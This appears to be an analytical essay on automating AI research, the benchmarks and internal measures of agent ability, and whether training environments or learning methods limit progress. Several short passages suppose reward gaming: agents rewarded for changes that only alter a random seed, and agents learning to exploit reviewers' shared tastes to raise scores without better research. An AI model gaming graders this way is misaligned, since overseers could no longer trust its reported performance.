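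Comparisons between companies give mixed evidence. Mantell and Stewart report that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's index in October. Both complete about 21% of the freelance projects, so for these two models general ability predicts the result well, and any differences in what Anthropic and OpenAI chose to train on had little effect on the total. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also roughly level on the index, and Epoch's staff found one much more useful than the other.

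## AI research as a domain developers chose to train for

AI companies want to hand much of their own research over to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also says the company has reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

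AI developers have more reason to train agents for AI research than for law or accounting, and they already own most of what they would need to do it. If developers' choices largely determine what agents are good at, agents should be good at AI research.

### The laboratory as its own customer

By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a figure of $2,400, which comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A $20,000 training task, about the highest price anyone in the environment trade reports paying, is cheap by comparison if it makes the agents noticeably better.

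The laboratory also avoids most of the costs of training agents for other domains. Its own engineers can write the tasks and recognize a good result. It doesn't need to imitate anyone's software, because the agents will work in its own code. Whenever a researcher gives an agent a job, the laboratory gets a realistic task, a record of the attempt and often some sign of whether it worked. OpenAI already uses a model to sort these sessions into successes and failures. The company describes this only as a way of measuring progress, but the same records could supply training tasks.

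Much of the work also produces a numerical result that a program can check. Researchers want to shorten training or lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Experiments are expensive because the only way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it. Researchers usually start with small models, though an improvement may disappear in a large one.

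### Speed runs, replications and the OpenRSI Index

In a nanoGPT speed run, the agent starts with a working program that trains a small language model. It makes a change, such as to how quickly the weights change during training, then runs the program and checks whether the model reached the required quality sooner. If so, it keeps the change and tries another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search of this kind by the company Prime Intellect, whose agents beat the human baseline.

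Karpathy's Autoresearch project runs a similar loop on a small model. Many of the improvements it found adjusted constants, and some only changed the random seed. A lucky seed improves the score without improving the method, so even a grader that simply measures running time or loss can reward the wrong changes.

Replication tests start from a finished study. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, has to make the code run, and reports what comes out. Other tests cover more of the work:

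| Test | What the agent does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reruns published studies | Whether the results match |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning contests | Results against human leaderboards |
| RE-Bench | Solves seven research-engineering problems | Results against experts with a time limit |
| PostTrainBench | Post-trains small language models | The models' test scores after a fixed time |
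| nanoGPT speed run | Rewrites a training program | Training speed and model quality |
| OpenRSI Index | Improves open model-building projects | Gain over the human recipe |

The OpenRSI Index, which is still a preview, is the most ambitious of these. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. OpenRSI turns well-known open projects into environments where an agent tries to beat the method people came up with. In one sample task, the agent designs an optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and tests it on six models ranging from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The range of sizes helps show whether an improvement holds as models grow.

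One run of that task takes 18,432 hours on an H100, an Nvidia processor for AI. A group of 64 attempts, of the kind laboratories use in reinforcement learning, would occupy 1,000 H100s for seven weeks. A laboratory could train on speed runs with tiny models, but the computing time needed for this task would hardly be practical.

None of the six is publicly known to have been used to train a leading model. OpenRSI calls its index an evaluation benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues list the others as evaluations or demonstrations. The leading laboratories keep their training tasks secret, so they may well train on tasks similar to these six. DeepSeek's code repairs and data-science problems are probably the closest of the tasks developers have disclosed. A few projects use scores to change the agent without updating the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, lets a coding agent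 rewrite its own scaffold and keeps the versions that score better.

In one publicly known exception, Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A low score for that model on such work would partly reflect a decision about what to release, and outsiders who test only public models may underestimate the models Anthropic's staff can use.

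### Good at watching training runs, poor at serving code

In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work on inference code, which runs finished models for users.

If agents were simply best at the work that is easiest to check, we would expect the reverse. A new version of inference code should give the same outputs as the old one while using less time or memory, and a program can test for that. OpenAI also employs people who know this code well, and it saves money whenever the code improves. The work therefore seems to meet both of Karpathy's conditions, that it is verifiable and that the lab cares about it. Monitoring is vaguer, because the agent has to notice that something in a long run looks odd and decide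 whether it matters.

The low score could have several causes. Inference code may be harder to check than it looks, since a change can work on one machine and fail when thousands of requests arrive at once. GitHub has many ordinary bug fixes to learn from, but little code for serving models at OpenAI's scale. Researchers may also hand over routine monitoring while saving their hardest problems for the coding agents. Two tasks that each take a person three hours aren't necessarily equally hard for a model.

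A 25% success rate can still be very useful when results are easy to check. If attempts were independent, eight of them would produce at least one success 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), and running the tests would show which attempts worked. This may explain why companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and cheaper, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Monitoring is different because an agent that misses a fault in a live run may not get another chance to catch it.

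These rates can also help test whether environment selection explains the uneven results. Agents succeed on 25% of inference tasks, which is well within the range where reinforcement learning works. Their success rate on monitoring tasks is already above 70%, the point at which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would move on to harder tasks. If environment selection is the explanation, the inference rate should climb quickly if OpenAI builds environments for inference code. If the rate stays low after heavy training, something other than a lack of environments is holding the agents back.

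OpenAI's success rates rely on a model to judge outcomes, and the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed a disproportionate share of vague tasks, so the remaining sample leans toward work that is easy to check. The successes also include tasks where people stepped in. Over the preceding six months, people had done so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

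For the same report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Help with technical problems has also grown, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. High-level planning is still a tiny share of the output. This could be because agents plan badly, because researchers like to do the planning themselves, or just because a plan takes fewer words than a program.

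Researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most predicted that agents able to pass the existing engineering tests would speed up AI research significantly. By May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* was arguing that agents had become good enough at coding to automate a major component of AI research. Part of its evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench, but this is weak support because OpenAI had already found many faulty tasks in the Verified version. OpenAI's record of what its own researchers delegate to agents is better evidence for the same conclusion.

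### Questions without an answer key

METR's latest measurements show fast progress on tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, were doubling every 3.6 months. But the models were weaker at judgment when they got no quick feedback. Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

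A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, but the designer of an evaluation may not learn that it was a bad idea until someone has spent weeks using it. Epoch AI also has a test for this kind of work, InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early evidence suggests AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who invented a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the original researchers reviewed the result as they would any other submission. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given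 data unlike its training data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the open web. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

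More money or time probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol made the opposite mistake, using up its budget in about two days with nearly 100 hours left, but its paper had much the same faults.

Two questions are too few to tell how agents would do at AI research in general. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they are known sceptics of runaway self-improvement. The models also predate the autumn releases. Still, the reviewers' complaints are specific, and an anonymous reviewer would probably also have objected to a conclusion drawn from a few hand-picked examples.

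### Which of these failures could training fix?

Some of the agents' failures were failures to follow instructions rather than lapses of taste. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get, and both ignored rules about how long to explore. A program can check all of these requirements, so a shortage of checkable rewards can't explain the failures. The agents seem to have lost track of instructions as their scaffold condensed a long history, and laboratories may have few training tasks that last for days. Training on long projects could plausibly fix such failures.

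The agents responded poorly to criticism. They got AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Over about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach.

The models seem better at recognizing weak research than at doing strong research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning, because a laboratory could reward the agent for papers the reviewer rates highly. But they can't tell whether their reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a model that rejects everything would have done just as well. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

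Human reviews of papers are a poor training signal. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Random disagreement slows training because it takes more examples to average out, but shared tastes among reviewers are worse because an agent can learn to exploit them.

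Cost is another obstacle. At up to $3,000 an attempt, a group of 64 attempts could cost $192,000 in model use at list prices, excluding the cost of processors, and take six days. A laboratory could reduce this by training on parts of the job, such as choosing the next experiment from a record of past ones. Anthropic ran a similar test, which examined what models would do next when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Each such moment could be a cheap training task if the laboratory trusted the judge.

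### Benchmark horizons and the work inside laboratories

The gap between clean tests and real research also affects how people read time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures for agents' performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. It measures a horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. For comparable models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available in September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

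Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. As a rough check on the first figure, OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's usual curve, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so the 80% horizon would be about half an hour. Naam's 12 minutes is shorter but of the same order of magnitude.

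Comparing horizons at an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger than comparing them at 50%. On METR's curve, a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, while in OpenAI's data it is about eleven times. If METR's curve holds for the benchmark estimate, the 33-fold gap at 80% shrinks to about 15-fold at 50%.

This pattern could arise because some tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose that 15% of the jobs researchers hand over can't be done, perhaps because the request is confused. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. A fairly small share of impossible requests at OpenAI would therefore be enough to make its agents look much worse at the 80% standard.

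Part of the remaining gap may come from how the two sides measure human time. People work much faster in code they know, as METR found with its own staff. If benchmark times come from people who are new to a task, and OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same job gets a much longer time on the benchmark. The benchmark estimates are also extrapolations. Naam converts scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index into task lengths, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours on its earlier set of tasks unreliable.

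Naam is right that nobody should expect an agent with a 26.7-hour benchmark horizon to do three days of a researcher's work unsupervised. Real jobs involve confused requests and unfamiliar code, and a useful assistant has to handle both. But the comparison is weaker evidence that agents lack the skills benchmarks measure. It also suggests that training for a domain doesn't close the gap between performance on tests and performance at work, even when the developer employs the experts and owns the code.

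### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

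Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, benchmark-targeted training also distorts estimates of how fast AI is progressing.

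METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

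Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

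The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in emphasis. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

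Unreleased internal models make it much harder to defend the reading that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looks only at public models could come to that reading.

The qualifier "well-specified tasks" is the most important part of METR's conclusion for the question of uneven capabilities. The index combines tests that a program or a fixed procedure can score. Anthropic could double how fast its models improve on those tests without improving their research judgment any faster.

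### What arrives early if research comes first

If laboratories get AI research agents that are excellent engineers but have mediocre judgment, the agents would speed up the parts of research that are mostly engineering. The next models would then improve most where engineering is the main obstacle. Training would get cheaper, and skills that a program can measure would keep improving. A laboratory's decision to train agents for its own work first would therefore affect when it gets good agents for work in other fields.

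The effect on other professions would depend on what it takes to build their environments. Copying an office application is largely programming, so better coding agents should make office environments cheaper. They would help less with contract law, where most of the cost is in deciding what makes a contract good. Even in office work, the savings are limited because the tasks usually cost more than the software. Models can write tasks too, but someone still has to check that the graders reward good work.

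Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this process can go very far without better judgment. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If agents do half of the work 100 times faster, the total speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace, because people would still be doing the other half.

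METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The disagreement is partly about how much of the work needs the judgment that the shadow evaluations tested. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a known measure. If most of it is steady improvement, agents could contribute a lot even if they are bad at choosing research questions.

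The other part of the disagreement, whether judgment can be trained, is easier to test. A laboratory could give its AI reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers, rewritten in a uniform style so that polish doesn't reveal quality, and see whether they can tell them apart. It could then train an agent on the reviewers' scores and have human experts grade its work on new questions. If the experts' grades rise along with the AI reviewers' scores, research judgment is another skill that had lacked a good enough training environment. If only the AI reviewers' scores rise, the agent has learned to get higher scores without doing better research.

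## Whether environments or learning ability are the scarcer input

A laboratory whose model drafts poor contracts has three main ways to spend more on the problem. It can buy better legal environments, run more training in the ones it has, or pay researchers to find a method that helps the model learn more from each attempt. The bottleneck claim is that better environments would help most. To test this, the laboratory could increase each input while keeping the others fixed, then compare the gains.

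### Why two inputs can each look binding

Suppose the gain from reinforcement learning, G, depends on the supply of good environments, E, and on compute, C:

G = 2 / (1/E + 1/C)

Compute is wasted without good tasks to spend it on, and tasks are useless without compute. Here are three invented laboratories:

| Environments | Compute | Gain now | Gain if environments double | Gain if compute doubles |
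|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 16 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 16 | 17.8 | 26.7 |

In the top row, doubling either input increases the gain by a third, and removing either one eliminates the gain. Someone could therefore honestly credit the whole gain to the environments or to the compute. In the second row, adding environments helps far more than adding compute, and in the third row the reverse is true.

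A laboratory can also move between rows. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3x per year. If a company's compute grows that fast and its supply of good tasks doesn't, environments will become the limiting input even if they weren't at first.

In the same formula, a learning method that extracts twice as much from every environment has the same effect as doubling E.

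The record of real models is ambiguous in the same way as the top row. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and they credit 18 months of gains to post-training and more RL compute. That is a good reason to think pretraining didn't cause the gains. But developers were also adding environments during those months, so the gains could have come from the compute, the environments or both.

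### The case for environments

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much the choice of training environment matters for developing general intelligence. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would lead a capable learner to general intelligence. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, few would, and most would produce a narrow specialist. Ngo took hard paths seriously because chess, Go and StarCraft had each looked like a test of intelligence but led to programs that could do little else. Human evolution did produce general intelligence, but this is only weak evidence against hard paths, because only beings whose environment had produced general intelligence could consider the question.

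One critic replied that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that researchers had plenty of games their programs still couldn't master. Ngo answered that the claim was mostly about later decades. Environments would be the bottleneck if researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute, but still didn't know what to train on to get general intelligence.

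Compute has grown enormously since then, and the researcher Kevin Lu, among others, thinks data has become the main constraint. Pretraining could draw on text that people had put on the internet for their own reasons, while reinforcement learning has no comparable supply of tasks. Barber and Denain cite Lu's view that scaling up environments is a key challenge for further progress. A founder told them that keeping up quality while scaling is the "number one bottleneck". A researcher at a newer laboratory added that a good collection needs tasks of steadily increasing difficulty that draw on common skills, which is harder to buy than a set of unrelated tasks. These are the opinions of people in the trade, but they describe a shortage of good tasks specifically, since developers can easily buy more tasks without necessarily getting more good ones.

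An experiment on pretraining also separates data from methods. In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that people credit clever algorithms for gains that came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but is far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed at the abilities people measure. Millidge admitted having little detailed evidence and suggested training old and new designs on old and new data.

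*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports an experiment that combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The researchers measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

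Replacing both at once gave a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year for six years), much less than 12.0 × 3.7, or 44. So these two inputs don't behave like E and C in the formula, where each makes the other more valuable. A developer who had only improved the data would have had most of the benefit.

This evidence is strong for small models trained on text but weaker for anything else. The largest runs used 10^19 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, which could still be millions of times more. The researchers point out that careful filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that many new designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Filtered web text is also very different from a training environment such as a simulated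 accounting department.

The answer also depends on the measure. A paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which readers debate in *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, attributes a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to specific changes in algorithms, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. That seems to leave a factor of about 3 for data. But the paper measures how well models predict a text collection, and better training data may improve performance on useful tasks much more. A co-author said in the discussion that they don't claim data explains the rest.

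One result is evidence against a shortage of tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that when mathematics problems are scarce, the total amount of training matters more than the number of different problems. *Learning from Less* (2026) summarizes the finding as showing that training on the same problems up to 25 times works nearly as well as training on fresh ones. If that held in every domain, 10,000 good tasks would be nearly as useful as 250,000, and most laboratories would run short of compute first. It probably doesn't. Surge AI's model, for example, stopped improving after one pass through its office tasks.

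### The case for better learning

Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the trade in environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that if a model could learn the way people do, nobody would need to build a copy of Excel for it to practise on. People don't train in advance on every program they might one day use. In Patel's view, if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

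Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said image classification was a textbook problem and a model for this would be easy to train. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and next week's task will be a different one, so it would never be worth building a training pipeline for each laboratory and task.

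A similar argument applies to robotics. A person with very little practice can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware must be good enough. An AI that learned as well as a person could presumably do the same. Companies collect data on folding laundry in a thousand homes because they don't have such an AI.

Patel answers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel agrees about browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. The second objection is that laboratories only need environments until they have automated AI research, because the automated researchers can then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel replies that automating a researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint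 slides, so laboratories that pay for such training must expect models to keep generalizing badly.

That last inference is weak. A company with office customers would want better slides this year even if it expected models to learn much better in three years. The either-or also leaves out a large middle ground, in which models pick up new skills on the job only when these are close to something they have practised. Much of the evidence on transfer fits this pattern.

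### How much experience do people and models need?

Direct comparisons of people and language models support Patel, though they are few and small. In the number game, players see one or more numbers that share a hidden property and judge which other numbers belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that people readily generalize from a single example, while GPT rarely generalized beyond the number it was given and needed several examples to do better.

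*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared an agent with people who answered the same questions after watching the same videos. Both improved with more videos. The paper concludes that people need only a handful, and often just one good one. But the smallest set it tested had 12 videos, and the researchers answered the questions themselves, so the claim about a single video rests mostly on their impressions.

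A fair comparison is also hard to define. The biologist learned a new slide preparation in minutes, after decades of visual experience and years of studying biology. A model comes prepared too, because it has read far more in pretraining than any person has. So the comparison measures how well each learner uses what it already knows, and people seem to be better at that.

Part of the problem may be that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each attempt. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts it with pretraining, where every token gives the model something to learn from. A pass-or-fail grader gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 2% pass rate, the average is 0.14 bits, which is very little for an attempt of 500,000 tokens, the length Erdil and colleagues assumed.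 The score also leaves out a lot of information in the record of the attempt, such as error messages and dead ends.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tried to use that information. Their method has two stages:

1. The model attempts a task several times with its earlier attempts in view, so that it can learn from its mistakes without any change to its weights.
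2. A "teacher" copy of the model reads a summary of those attempts and goes back through the recorded history, saying at each point what it would do next. Training then adjusts a "student" copy, which can't see the summary, to make the same choices.

The second stage needs no new attempts. The researchers compared the method with standard reinforcement learning on 749 software tasks and six text adventures:

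| | Software tasks solved | Text-adventure score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Imitating the recorded attempts directly | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |
| The two-stage method | 51.4% | 43.8 |

The two-stage method also used 9.6 times fewer attempts than reinforcement learning on the software tasks and 57.2 times fewer on the games. The tasks and graders were the same throughout, so the environments can't explain the difference. This is about as close as anyone has come to changing the learning method while keeping the environments fixed.

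However, these scores are for tasks the model had practised on, so they show how quickly a model can master a given task but not whether it needs fewer tasks to become good at software in general. Patel's complaint is mainly about the number of tasks. A method could learn ten times as much from each attempt and still need a separate environment for every application.

Fewer attempts would still make a big difference where each attempt is expensive. With 9.6 times fewer attempts, the $64,000 bill for training on one biology task would fall to about $6,700. Gou and colleagues give battery testing and legal review as other examples of work with expensive attempts. A better learning method could therefore make it affordable to train in domains that developers have skipped, and an outsider seeing the results might well credit the new environments rather than the learning method.

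### Rival explanations or one fact?

Both sides accept that today's models need a lot of purpose-built practice, and much of the disagreement is about how to describe that fact. Someone who takes the learning method as given will say that environments are scarce, while someone who takes the environments as given will say that the model is a poor learner. Millidge says both. In the same post, Millidge credits data with most of the progress, compares the environment trade to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid specialists to have their knowledge written out as rules, and concludes that models still lack the "core of learning".

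The usual accounting of AI progress combines data with algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less training compute for the same capability "through better algorithms or data", and notes that people usually call all such progress algorithmic.

A commenter in *we run out of data in 2028-2031* describes an alternative to Millidge's pessimism. AI companies find a valuable skill that models lack, build environments for it, train on them, and move on to the next skill. Even if each model is a poor learner, the company as a whole learns quickly. Models went from school-level to expert mathematics in less time than a student takes to do the same. On this view, the process could automate most jobs within a decade or so without any breakthrough in learning, and it would speed up as AI built more of the environments.

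Whether that works depends on how much training each new skill takes. The commenter hopes that a model trained on enough different tasks will need less and less practice for the next one. Suppose the first office application takes 5,000 tasks to learn and each later one takes 20% fewer than the one before. The total for any number of applications would never exceed 25,000 tasks (5,000 / 0.2). If every application takes 5,000 tasks instead, 1,000 applications take five million. At $1,000 per task, that costs $5 billion, not including any new tasks needed when the software is updated.

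These numbers are invented, but laboratories could measure the real ones by recording how many tasks a model needs to reach a fixed standard in each new domain, and whether that number falls from one generation to the next. If it falls, learning is improving in the sense Patel cares about, whatever the cause. The commenter wants the same kind of figures, along with an estimate of what it would cost to train models for every major job as they have been trained for mathematics and coding. The commenter also complains that companies disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to work these out.

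Patel's macrophage example would be a problem even if the number fell, because no company can prepare an environment for a task that a biologist has only just invented. A model has to learn such a task from instructions and a few examples, so more environments would help only if they taught it to learn that way. They might, since developers can build environments that reward learning something new during the task. But then the environments would be improving learning ability, and the two explanations would no longer be separate.

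### Would better environments speed up progress?

Increasing even the most valuable input may not make AI improve faster than it has been. In 2025, some people argued that early RL training had used bad environments and that capabilities would jump once laboratories had good ones. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

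Greenblatt argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, most of which look like huge breakthroughs to the people working on them. Better environments probably produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and progress would slow without further improvements to them. The prospect of better environments is therefore a reason to expect the trend to continue. A jump above the trend would require something more, such as environments being a far better use of money than the companies' previous spending. Greenblatt thought there was little public evidence for that.

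Readers commented on *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that the trend in METR's time horizons, which Greenblatt relied on, was noisy and only about two years long. Another doubted that everything was already "priced in", because laboratories are short of people and of ways to test ideas, and could easily be neglecting a good investment. A third expected a sudden improvement in computer use once somebody built a huge set of graphical tasks, such as all 150,000 games on the Steam store with a record of whether the AI won.

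The most serious objection is that AI could start building the environments. Greenblatt accepts that this could eventually accelerate progress, but expects the acceleration to be gradual because models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. This argument seems right about the order of events but is weaker evidence about their speed, and by late 2026 models were writing most of the leading laboratories' code.

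In spring 2026, Greenblatt wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that progress had beaten expectations. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the best models had an even chance of completing work that would take a person between a month and several years. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long.

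The forecast pace was too slow, but this doesn't show that better environments caused the faster progress. Greenblatt's main explanation is that a model can write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes them. Easy checking therefore helps both in training and on the job. Greenblatt also credits better scaffolds, and expected increased training compute to add to the gains during 2026.

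Whether progress has been above trend also depends on where the trend starts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, when horizons doubled every 3.5 months, was a temporary effect of reinforcement learning. Two years at that rate would still leave models with horizons about ten times as long as the older seven-month doubling would have given them. The first big investment in reinforcement learning and its environments did coincide with a jump above the older trend, but growth since then has stayed close to the newer one, with METR's most recent estimate at a doubling every 3.6 months.

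Greenblatt's comments on judgment give more support to the view that environments are the scarcer input. Models often make poor choices in cases that aren't straightforward, and Greenblatt thinks this improves through pretraining or through reinforcement learning in the relevant domain, with little transfer between domains. Pretraining progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If this is right, a laboratory that wants better legal judgment soon has no good substitute for legal environments. This is one researcher's impression from working with the models, but it fits the difficulty research agents had in choosing what to pursue.

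### What the spending figures can and can't show

Laboratories spend little on environments compared with compute, which may seem odd if environments are so important. Barber and Denain mention a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. They compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026, which is about $19 billion, so the first figure is roughly 5% of the second.

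The comparison is rough because it sets a plan at one company against a projection for a larger one, and because the $19 billion also pays for pretraining and for experiments with new learning methods. Newer figures don't settle the ratio either. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许 reports that analysts estimated in July 2026 that the major laboratories' data budgets would exceed $10 billion this year, but that seems to cover more than environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* puts the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data companies at about $500 million a year, also without a separate figure for environments. Compute probably still costs several times as much as all training data, and many times as much as environments alone.

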